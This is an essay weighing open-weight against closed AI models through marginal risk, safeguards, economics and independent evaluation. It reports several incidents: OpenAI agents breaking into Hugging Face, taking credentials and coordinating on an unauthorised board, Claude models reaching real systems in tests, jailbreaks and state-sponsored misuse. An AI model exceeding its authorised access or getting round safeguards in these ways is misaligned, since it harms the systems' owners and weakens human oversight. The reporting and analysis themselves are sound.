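The usual objection to studies of dangerous abilities is that they don't measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what textbooks, search engines and older models already pose. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for judging marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first identifies a specific threat, then asks how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. Only then does the analyst look for evidence of what an open model adds, how easily people could defend against the added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped several steps.

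*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss copies that it had deliberately made more dangerous. The study compared these copies with other open-weight models as well as with o3, OpenAI's closed model. The copies did slightly better than existing open models in some biology tests but did not substantially extend what open models could do. OpenAI treated this as a reason to release gpt-oss. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself and wanted to release the models.

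How much risk an open release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. GLM-5.3 gave criminals a noticeably better tool than Kimi K3. It added almost no ability beyond that of Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations. The right comparison is with what criminals could use at the time, including closed models to the extent that criminals can get round their safeguards. Someone who trusts those safeguards will therefore see more marginal risk in an open release than someone who thinks they hardly work.

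Comparing each release only with the one before can also hide a large total increase in risk. Ten models in a row could each add a little, and each developer could truthfully say that its own model had changed almost nothing. Marginal risk is a fair standard for judging one developer's decision, but a government also has to consider how much risk the whole series is adding over time.

Closed developers also argue from marginal risk when it helps them. In June 2026 the US government objected that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. That argument is reasonable, and an open-weight developer whose model can do no more than existing ones should be able to make it on the same terms.

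### What defenders gain, and the attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and cannot always get them from closed services. Their best example is a July 2026 attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, which the company describes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

An AI agent uploaded or used a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines. The agent collected passwords and other credentials there, then moved into several internal systems over a weekend. It took many thousands of actions. The agent reached some internal data, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with the site's public models.

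The company's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion. Its engineers then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days, without sending any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

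Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to check it before they need it. It also said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which some accounts of the case leave out. Hugging Face had an interest in the story because its business depends on open models, but it was also the victim and knew which requests the providers had blocked.

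A closed developer could fix part of this problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But a company attacked on a Saturday may not be on the list, and even an approved company might not want to send its passwords to a supplier. Only a model running on the company's own machines avoids both problems. That model doesn't have to be the most dangerous one available. GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than the best closed models but still good enough to read a log. Defenders need stronger models for other work, especially finding flaws in their own software before an attacker does, and restricting a model like Mythos hurts them most in that work.

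Joshua Saxe, until recently the technical lead for AI security at Meta, thinks AI will help both attackers and defenders. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that it has so far favoured defenders, partly by helping them fix large numbers of bugs. He also expects governments to train open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons. The threat from state attackers is a weak reason to withhold weights, since a well-funded, skilled government may be able to train or steal a model anyway.

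In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that people should stop concentrating on how to deny attackers the best models. He was more worried about GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, than about Mythos, which Anthropic kept restricted. He expects attackers to search secretly for unknown software flaws and run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. If he is right that capable models are already out of anyone's control, spending money on repairing software will do more good than arguing about the next release.

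But the two policies can work together. AISI points out that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to act. On this view, withholding weights is worthwhile even if every ability eventually becomes public. The benefit depends on how defenders use the months in between. Glasswing's 10,000 discoveries protected only the people who installed the resulting fixes, and many owners of older equipment never install any.

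### When closed models fail

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted its own models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The attack was apparently an accident. Wei uses the case to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. The argument is strong for accidents, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers even though OpenAI had kept the weights private.

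Anthropic has had similar accidents. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and its later assessment describes four. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the open internet. The public version's safeguards were off, as is normal in such tests.

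These accidents weaken the general claim that closed models are safe. They weaken the narrower claim about misuse less, because filters and account monitoring are meant to control customers, and no customer caused the accidents. Anthropic could also search its records afterwards. Its software scanned a large collection of stored transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. If someone running a downloaded model on their own hardware had made the same mistake, the developer would have had no transcripts to search.

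Customers misuse closed models too. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believes the Chinese government sponsored was using Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. The group got into a small number of them. Claude did most of the work with little human help, so the safeguards had failed. Anthropic then closed the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection methods. Both sides can fairly cite this case. The attackers got what they wanted from a closed model for a while, but they also left a trail that led Anthropic to remove them. They would not have left that trail if they had run a model on their own computers.

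Anthropic said in its June 2026 statement that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It tries to make most jailbreaks narrow, so that each unlocks only a little, and to make a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking help, very hard to find. Monitoring is supposed to catch what gets through. Before Fable 5's launch, the American and British governments, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because they can't see Anthropic's filters or its records of misuse.

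The case for withholding weights also assumes that nobody steals them. A thief would have a model with none of the outside controls, just as if the developer had published it, but honest defenders and researchers would not have a copy. Poor security therefore reduces the protection the public gets from keeping a model closed. Saxe told ChinaTalk that leading AI companies have the security culture of a "grad student lab", with staff racing to release products.

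### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

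The letter gave no details of the danger. As Anthropic understood it, officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the method mainly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic disputed the decision but obeyed it. The shutdown was temporary.

The shutdown of Fable 5 is the best practical demonstration of what withholding weights makes possible. No government could have shut down an open-weight model this way, because everyone with a copy could have kept running it. If Fable 5 really had been helping people to attack hospitals, a complete shutdown within days would have been extremely valuable.

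By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5, because of a technique most of them had never heard of. Businesses that had built products on the model could not keep them running and had nobody to appeal to. Anthropic's staff could not help, because the government had the final decision. Customers outside the United States had particular reason to worry, because the order had singled out foreigners.

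Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but that this order met none of those conditions. It also warned that if regulators recalled every model with one narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything. Central control can therefore stop an ordinary model as well as a dangerous one, depending on who exercises it and on what evidence.

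Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* links the two events and argues that open models become more attractive as the American government and companies tighten access to American AI. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a large model takes more than a day to prepare, but a foreign company that wanted a model the American government couldn't cut off now had an obvious choice.

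This is the basis of another objection to withholding weights, that restrictions push users to where nobody can see what they do. A researcher whose questions trigger a filter may move to a downloaded model with no filter. Someone who can't open an account may buy access from a reseller, as the attackers described by the British agency did. The developer then sees one busy account shared by many strangers, which makes its monitoring much less useful. Hugging Face's engineers also moved from a monitored service to an unmonitored one, though for a good purpose.

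No one has measured how many users restrictions drive to open models, or how many of those users would do harm. The objection is strongest against filters that block a lot of legitimate work, because they drive away harmless users whose fault reports were useful. Anthropic concedes that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. The objection is weaker against restrictions on the few abilities that no open model yet has, because users have no equivalent alternative until an open model catches up.

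### Making open models safer

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are published. The most direct method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the information in the model and only trains the model not to provide it.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a training set and used the rest to train models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of relevant material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

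The method has limits. The models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a search tool or a folder of scientific papers could supply much of what the filter removed. The experiment also used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from others that the filter left in.

Filtering training data is also better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave out most papers on dangerous viruses and still train a good programming assistant, but finding flaws in code is part of programming well. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to be better at coding and long tasks, and reported that it had also become better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A developer that removed this ability might also remove much of the coding ability that customers pay for.

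Amodei mentions another approach, modular training, which Anthropic has worked on with the AI company AE Studio. He calls it promising but gives no results. The idea, as its name suggests, is to train a model in separable parts, which might let a developer publish a version without the dangerous ones.

Developers can also make publication safer without new training methods. They can test the most dangerous version of a model they can make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or give defenders early access, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Both precautions must come before the weights are released, and they take time, so a careful developer may lose customers to a competitor that skips them.

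## The case that withholding weights protects investment

Closed developers also have a commercial reason to keep weights private. A company that publishes them lets competitors sell the model without having paid for its expensive training run. If developers can't afford to publish their best models, outsiders will only have weaker ones to inspect.

### Why a copy is cheaper to sell than an original

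A developer pays for computing power, data and researchers before a model has any customers, and this cost is the same however many people later use the model. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who hosts the model has to pay for each answer it produces, mainly for chips and electricity, but only the developer also has to recover the cost of training. When several hosts offer the same model, competition pushes the price down towards the running cost, which may leave the developer with too little to pay for the training.

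Wing's *Kimi* (2026), an investor's analysis, estimates that closed developers keep more than 80% of what customers pay for their programming interfaces after running costs, while hosts of open models keep about 40–45%. Suppose that a model cost $1 billion to train and costs $2 per million tokens to run. Both of those figures are invented. Combined with Wing's estimates, they give roughly these results:

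| | Developer with a closed model | Host with a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $3.50 |
| Running cost | $2 | $2 |
| Left over | $8 | $1.50 |
| Training bill to recover | $1 billion | None |

The closed developer recovers its billion dollars after selling 125 trillion tokens. If it published the weights and had to match the host's price, it would need to sell about 667 trillion, more than five times as many, while sharing the market with every host. In practice, open models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of equal ability, according to two studies cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026).

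Only part of the closed developer's $8 is profit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Research, training and staff presumably account for much of the gap between 11% and Wing's 80%. Anthropic has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power. That is about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, so the company is counting on rapid growth.

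Withholding the weights lets a developer keep its price high until somebody else trains a model that is nearly as good. Open-weight developers have recently needed only about three to seven months to do that, depending on the ability measured. A developer that publishes its weights on launch day gives up even this short period of protection.

### Who makes the argument

When OpenAI began in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code. It released its first language model openly. It then released GPT-2 in stages, citing the danger of misuse, and kept the weights of GPT-3 and most later models private. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, omitted even the model's size and training method. OpenAI gave safety as one reason and "the competitive landscape" as another. As Björkegren recounts, some observers noted that the industry had become secretive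 just as its models became commercially useful.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, made a broader argument the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. In a post reproduced by onusoz (2026), he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on things like data centres and chips. He thought that if open models came to dominate, the state would probably end up providing AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism". He recalled that while he was in government, people who wanted faster AI progress lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups would have trained models there at a subsidy and then given them away.

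Nathan Lambert, who supports open weights, agrees with Ball about the slowdown. *Kimi K3*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, argues that strong open models cut the profit margins of closed developers, which leaves them with less to reinvest. Investors then expect those companies to be worth less in the long run, so raising money becomes harder. But Lambert considers this "a net good for society" because cheaper models would spread more widely through the economy, and slower progress at the frontier would give people more time to deal with new abilities.

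So Ball's economics can be right without being a reason to oppose open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic backed a July petition for tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development, so the company could hardly object to open weights just because they slow development. It could object that they slow American developers in particular, since free Chinese models take revenue from them and Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States.

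*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, warned investors that distillation could make its models less distinctive and let competitors launch products at lower cost. The filing also describes the weights as a prime target for state-sponsored theft. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning shows that Anthropic considered the threat worth disclosing, but not how much money it expects to lose.

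Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that protection from competitors "has never been my goal". The filing doesn't contradict him, because a company can worry about being copied without asking for a ban on open weights. But he does want the government to act against large-scale distillation, which would protect Anthropic's revenue whatever his reasons.

### How distillation erodes the returns on a closed model

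A company that distils a closed model trains its own model on the closed model's answers, and so gets some of what the original developer learned through costly training. Withholding the weights can't prevent this, because the developer has to sell answers to earn anything.

In the example above, suppose a rival could get close to the original model's ability for $200 million, another invented figure. It could charge $5 per million tokens, half the developer's price, and recover its costs after selling 67 trillion tokens. The developer would have to cut its own price or lose customers, perhaps before it had recovered most of its billion dollars.

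Amodei says distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not level with them. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why the accounts could be hard to spot.

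It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. The White House had accused Moonshot of using it to build Kimi K3. Ball, despite working for one of Anthropic's closed-weight rivals, doubted that distillation could explain how good the model was, and Lambert thought it had contributed relatively little. If they are right, stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

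The July letter and Anthropic both favour targeted measures against unlawful distillation, and differ mainly in emphasis. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted to protect the technique itself from broad limits, while Amodei described distillation as a way for China to get round limits on its chip supply. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also argues from national security, warning that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A court assessing Anthropic's losses would care about revenue, while an official deciding on sanctions would care more about chips and safeguards.

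Existing copyright law may not help Anthropic much. *License to Distill*, a legal essay by the investment firm Variant, concludes that an infringement suit would probably fail because Anthropic likely owns no valid copyright in the material. Even if it did, the company that distilled the model could argue fair use. Axios notes that critics also point to the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. That makes Anthropic an awkward advocate for stronger protection, but it doesn't show whether Congress should provide it.

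Stout would leave most of the work of stopping abuse to the developers. They can see new accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can, so they can usually stop it at the lowest cost. He adds that restricting open models because closed developers failed to secure their services would weaken those developers' incentive to improve security. This is a good argument against restricting open weights, but a weaker one against penalties for fraud, since bank robbery is a crime even though banks are best placed to prevent it.

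### Earning money from published weights

Stout's main answer to Ball is that companies can profit from a product they don't control. Linux is free and does much of what Windows and macOS do, yet it became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud-computing business. Economists call this strategy commoditising a complement, in which a company helps to make one product cheap so that people buy more of another that it sells. Stout also replies that customers will keep paying for the best models if they are valuable, and that if customers switch to free ones, the best models weren't worth the extra price.

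This argument works when the free model is a slightly weaker one that somebody else paid to train, but not when it is an exact copy of the developer's own. Customers who move to a cheaper host may value the model at far more than it cost to train, but the developer gets none of what they pay. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because many companies and volunteers have shared its cost over decades, whereas a model developer has to pay for a training run before it can sell anything.

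Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and sells chips to people who run these and other open models. Cloud companies earn money by hosting open models. Wing expects about $90 billion a year in profit margin to move from developers to hosting and computing by 2030. That forecast assumes a $250 billion market and that the present difference in margins persists.

Closed developers can profit from complements too. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the difficulty of switching suppliers doesn't fade in the same way. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their work that they can't easily replace it with another model. If so, Anthropic could lose its lead and still keep many of its customers, so secret weights are only part of what protects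 its revenue.

Chinese developers provide the most direct test of whether withholding weights protects investment, because several of them publish models close to the frontier. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Customers were paying for a model whose weights Moonshot had promised to give away within days. Their subscriptions show demand, but they don't show that Moonshot recovered the cost of training. Few customers could run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves, so a smaller model might not have sold as well once its weights were public.

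Ball thinks Chinese companies publish weights partly out of conviction and partly because they are behind and few people would pay for a second-best Chinese model. Lambert thinks they originally did it to attract users, attention and feedback. He also points out that they have raised far less capital than their American rivals, and that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next advance. Alibaba usually kept its largest models closed before it announced in July that it would publish Qwen 3.8. The Chinese companies therefore show that a developer can publish weights and earn revenue while staying close behind the leaders, but not yet that a developer can pay for leading the field this way.

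Some American officials see the free models as a trade problem. Stout replies that a predatory pricing case usually requires a plausible way for the company to recover its losses later, and that a company giving away weights has no obvious way to do so. But such a company could keep its next model closed once enough businesses depended on its service. Lambert thinks China's economic planners expect to win users first and profit later, as they did with cars and solar panels.

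A developer can also publish weights under a licence that restricts commercial use, as Meta and the French company Mistral have done. A host that had to buy a licence would help pay for training. Such a licence is easier to enforce against a large cloud company than against a small host abroad, and it removes some of the freedom that makes open weights attractive.

### What investors have done

If open releases threatened closed developers' profits, the share prices of companies that depend on AI might fall when an open model was released. Björkegren examined 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed, and tracked financial markets from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases than closed ones in 2023 and 2024. But the results were too noisy to rely on, and over the whole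 period Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases.

The results for government bonds were clearer. Yields on 30-year US bonds, the return investors get for lending to the government, fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Björkegren suggests as one possible explanation that open models encourage a wider range of companies to invest in AI, which would increase demand for borrowing. In that case, open weights might redirect investment without reducing it, contrary to Ball's prediction. But the pattern could also reflect changed expectations of economic growth or catastrophe, or other news that happened to coincide with the releases. The evidence that open releases raised yields was also weaker than the evidence that open and closed releases had different effects.

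The money that closed developers have raised is more direct evidence. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek released R1. By the time of its October filing, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Open models had not stopped investors from funding frontier developers. Investors might have put in even more without open models, though, and they may be assuming that these models will stay a few months behind. Lambert accepts that open models make fundraising harder but still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the world's most valuable companies.

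### When a developer would choose to publish

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In their model, a developer has already built a general-purpose AI model with performance *α₀*. It chooses how open to make the model, on a scale *ω* that runs up to 1 for fully open. A second company then fine-tunes it for a particular use, which raises its performance to *α₁*. The two companies share the revenue, which the researchers set equal to *α₁*. Without regulation, the developer's profit is:

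(*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*))*α₁* − *α₀ω* − *c*(1 − *ω*)*α₁*

The first term is the developer's income. With a closed model, the developer gets a share *δ* of the revenue, and the two companies bargain over the size of that share. With an open one, it gets only *ε*, the value of a better reputation. The second term is the cost of documenting and releasing an open model. The third is the cost of running the model for customers, which the developer avoids by publishing the model. Publishing also makes fine-tuning cheaper, so the second company improves the model more and there is more revenue to share.

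When outsiders improve a weak model, the improvement can be worth more to the developer than the fees it gives up, so the developer opens the model partway. A strong model earns plenty without outside help, so the developer generally keeps it closed. This matches the practice of companies such as Google, which publishes weaker models and sells access to stronger ones.

Qiu and colleagues then add a regulator that imposes a cost *p* on any model less open than a threshold *θ*. This resembles the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some duties, though not if their developers charge for them. The developer will open its model to the threshold only if *p* is greater than *θ*((*δ* − *ε* − *c*)*α₁* + *α₀*). In general, the better the model, the more valuable the exemption has to be. If the threshold is too demanding, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the cost, which leaves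 both companies worse off. If both the threshold and the cost are too high, the developer withdraws the model.

A modest exemption for releasing weights would mostly attract weaker models, while the most capable ones, which worry regulators most, would stay closed. Developers may also keep strong models closed to prevent misuse, a motive Qiu and colleagues leave out.

The model can't settle Ball's claim, because it starts after the developer has paid for the original training. It shows when a developer would publish a finished AI model, but not whether the prospect of having to publish would have stopped the developer from building one. It also leaves out competition between developers, though a company with a strong rival might publish to weaken that rival's business.

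### Commercial interests on both sides

Tom's Hardware sorted the first 25 signatories of the July letter into chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security companies, venture funds and developers that already publish weights. Most of them would benefit from cheaper models. Nvidia has a particular interest because anyone can run open weights in their own data centre and, unlike Google and Amazon, most of those buyers don't design their own chips. OpenAI and Google, which signed later, had more to lose, but signing did not require them to publish anything.

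Anthropic's interest is just as clear. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, sets out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Investors would pay less if they expected free models to take Anthropic's customers. Some of the people assessing the dispute also have ties to one side. Ball works for OpenAI, and Björkegren discloses an advisory role at an institute run by Microsoft, which signed the letter.

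These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong. Nvidia would sell more chips if open models spread, but competition between hosts would still lower prices for customers. Anthropic would earn less if others could copy its models, but a host still has no training costs to recover. Anyone can check that reasoning without trusting either company. A company's interests matter more when it is the only source for a fact. Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts comes from its own records, and a government that wants to punish Chinese companies based on that count should ask to see those records.

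## Opening closed models to inspection without publishing them

Customers and legislators need to know what a model can do, how its developer tested it and what the tests missed. They rarely need the weights themselves. A developer could answer those questions and still keep the weights from its competitors, so protecting its investment doesn't require secrecy about safety. But someone has to choose what outsiders see, and at present the developer usually does.

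### Safety reports that developers write themselves

Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages. Its own staff examine the models, choose which results to publish, and decide whether a bad result should delay a release. Amodei conceded this weakness in September 2026, writing, "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", in a passage that Brittney Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

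California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned advice on this problem in September 2024, the month he vetoed S.B. 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would have to publish information on subjects the public knows little about, such as where they got their data and how they tested a model before release, and outsiders would then check it. The report also favours protection for whistleblowers and a legal safe harbour for independent evaluators, though it doesn't endorse any particular bill.

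Much of its case comes from the history of the tobacco and oil industries. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the cigarette companies' own research confirmed it, but they told the public that the science was uncertain. The United States did not require a warning on cigarette packs until 1966, and that warning was a single line. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient, because a company can still distort what the evidence means.

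Publishing a model's weights would let outsiders study the model, but it would not give them the developer's own findings about it. With tobacco, for example, anyone could buy a cigarette and study it, and independent scientists had studied smokers and found that smoking was dangerous. But the public still lacked the companies' own findings, which might have ended the argument years earlier.

### Fact labels

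a16z, the venture capital firm, wants a much smaller duty. A developer would publish a fact sheet with each new model, giving its release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the location of the company's headquarters and links to its terms of service. Scores on well-established benchmarks might be included too. The developer would fill in the sheet itself and correct any important error it learned about. Companies that fine-tune somebody else's model would be exempt.

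The firm objects to broader rules partly because compliance costs fall hardest on startups. It also argues that the US Constitution limits what the government can force a company to say. A federal appeals court has ruled against two California laws on that ground, one requiring companies to assess risks to children and the other requiring them to report how they moderate content.

The constitutional point is serious for anyone drafting a disclosure law in the United States. But a label confined to undisputed facts will mostly repeat what developers already advertise. A buyer would not have learned from it that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for customers in Tibet, and it would not help a hacker's victims. Even a16z, which invests in the startups it wants to protect, accepts that without disclosure laws the public might come to understand closed models less well than open ones.

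### Testing by government institutes

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI are examiners that the developer did not choose. They can test a closed model before its release, as both governments did with the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and they decide which of their tests to keep private. But the American scheme is voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part, and a bad result does not by itself stop a release. Government testers also work for politicians, who may want domestic companies to look good, as the announcement of CAISI's DeepSeek results showed.

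In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026, Amodei proposed making such tests compulsory. According to The Decoder, he called for qualified third parties to test models in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk or withdraw one already on sale. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before the aircraft fly. The power to withdraw a model would work only on closed models.

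### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei went further. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and asked governments to require its rivals to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

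The main evaluator so far is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six of its employees have received Anthropic equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it gives this access because some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. It also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

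METR, which Anthropic chose, cannot stop a release, so its influence comes from what it publishes. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that evaluators would be able to publish without Anthropic's editorial control, but in practice the company has kept the right to redact confidential information.

### What deep access uncovered in 2026

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR also read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".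 METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and in September Amodei publicly warned that AI was speeding up its own development. But the August report left out how unsure Anthropic was about whether the models had crossed the threshold, and nobody could have learned of that uncertainty from the weights.

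METR had found a plainer mistake in the February report, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on an internal survey about use of the company's model. METR (2026) pointed out in a review published in May that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and coarse to show much anyway. METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

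A March review by METR (2026) also noted minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. METR was more confident that the model was safe because the public had already used it for weeks without a major incident. Ordinary use of a closed service can therefore also provide evidence. METR separately found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

Outsiders have also investigated OpenAI. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the accidental attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI's agents coordinating for days on an unauthorised message board. The blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) says OpenAI's own report left the most important questions unanswered and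 played down the agents' behaviour. That is one commentator's opinion, but OpenAI did have more reason than the investigators to keep its account undramatic.

### What the public still cannot check

In November, METR published its own estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and taken no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. One calculation that included other developers' models gave only 1.4 times.

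Readers have to take most of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report with it because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

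METR had at least secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether they mattered, so readers can discount the findings accordingly. But if a legislature cannot see the evidence, it has to trust an evaluator the developer picked instead of the developer itself.

### Access that depends on permission

Gold, who wants the law to require publication of weights, expects the leading companies to shape other rules in their own favour, including those for embedded evaluators. Gyges (2026) objects more directly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client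 would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to confidential information. By METR's own account, each company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have made the withdrawal public. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant, and it admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions. The companies could not, however, veto the final report.

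Evaluators do not need a developer's cooperation to test a model with published weights, so the developer cannot stop an evaluation by withdrawing it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of GPT and Claude models as partnerships, but METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement.

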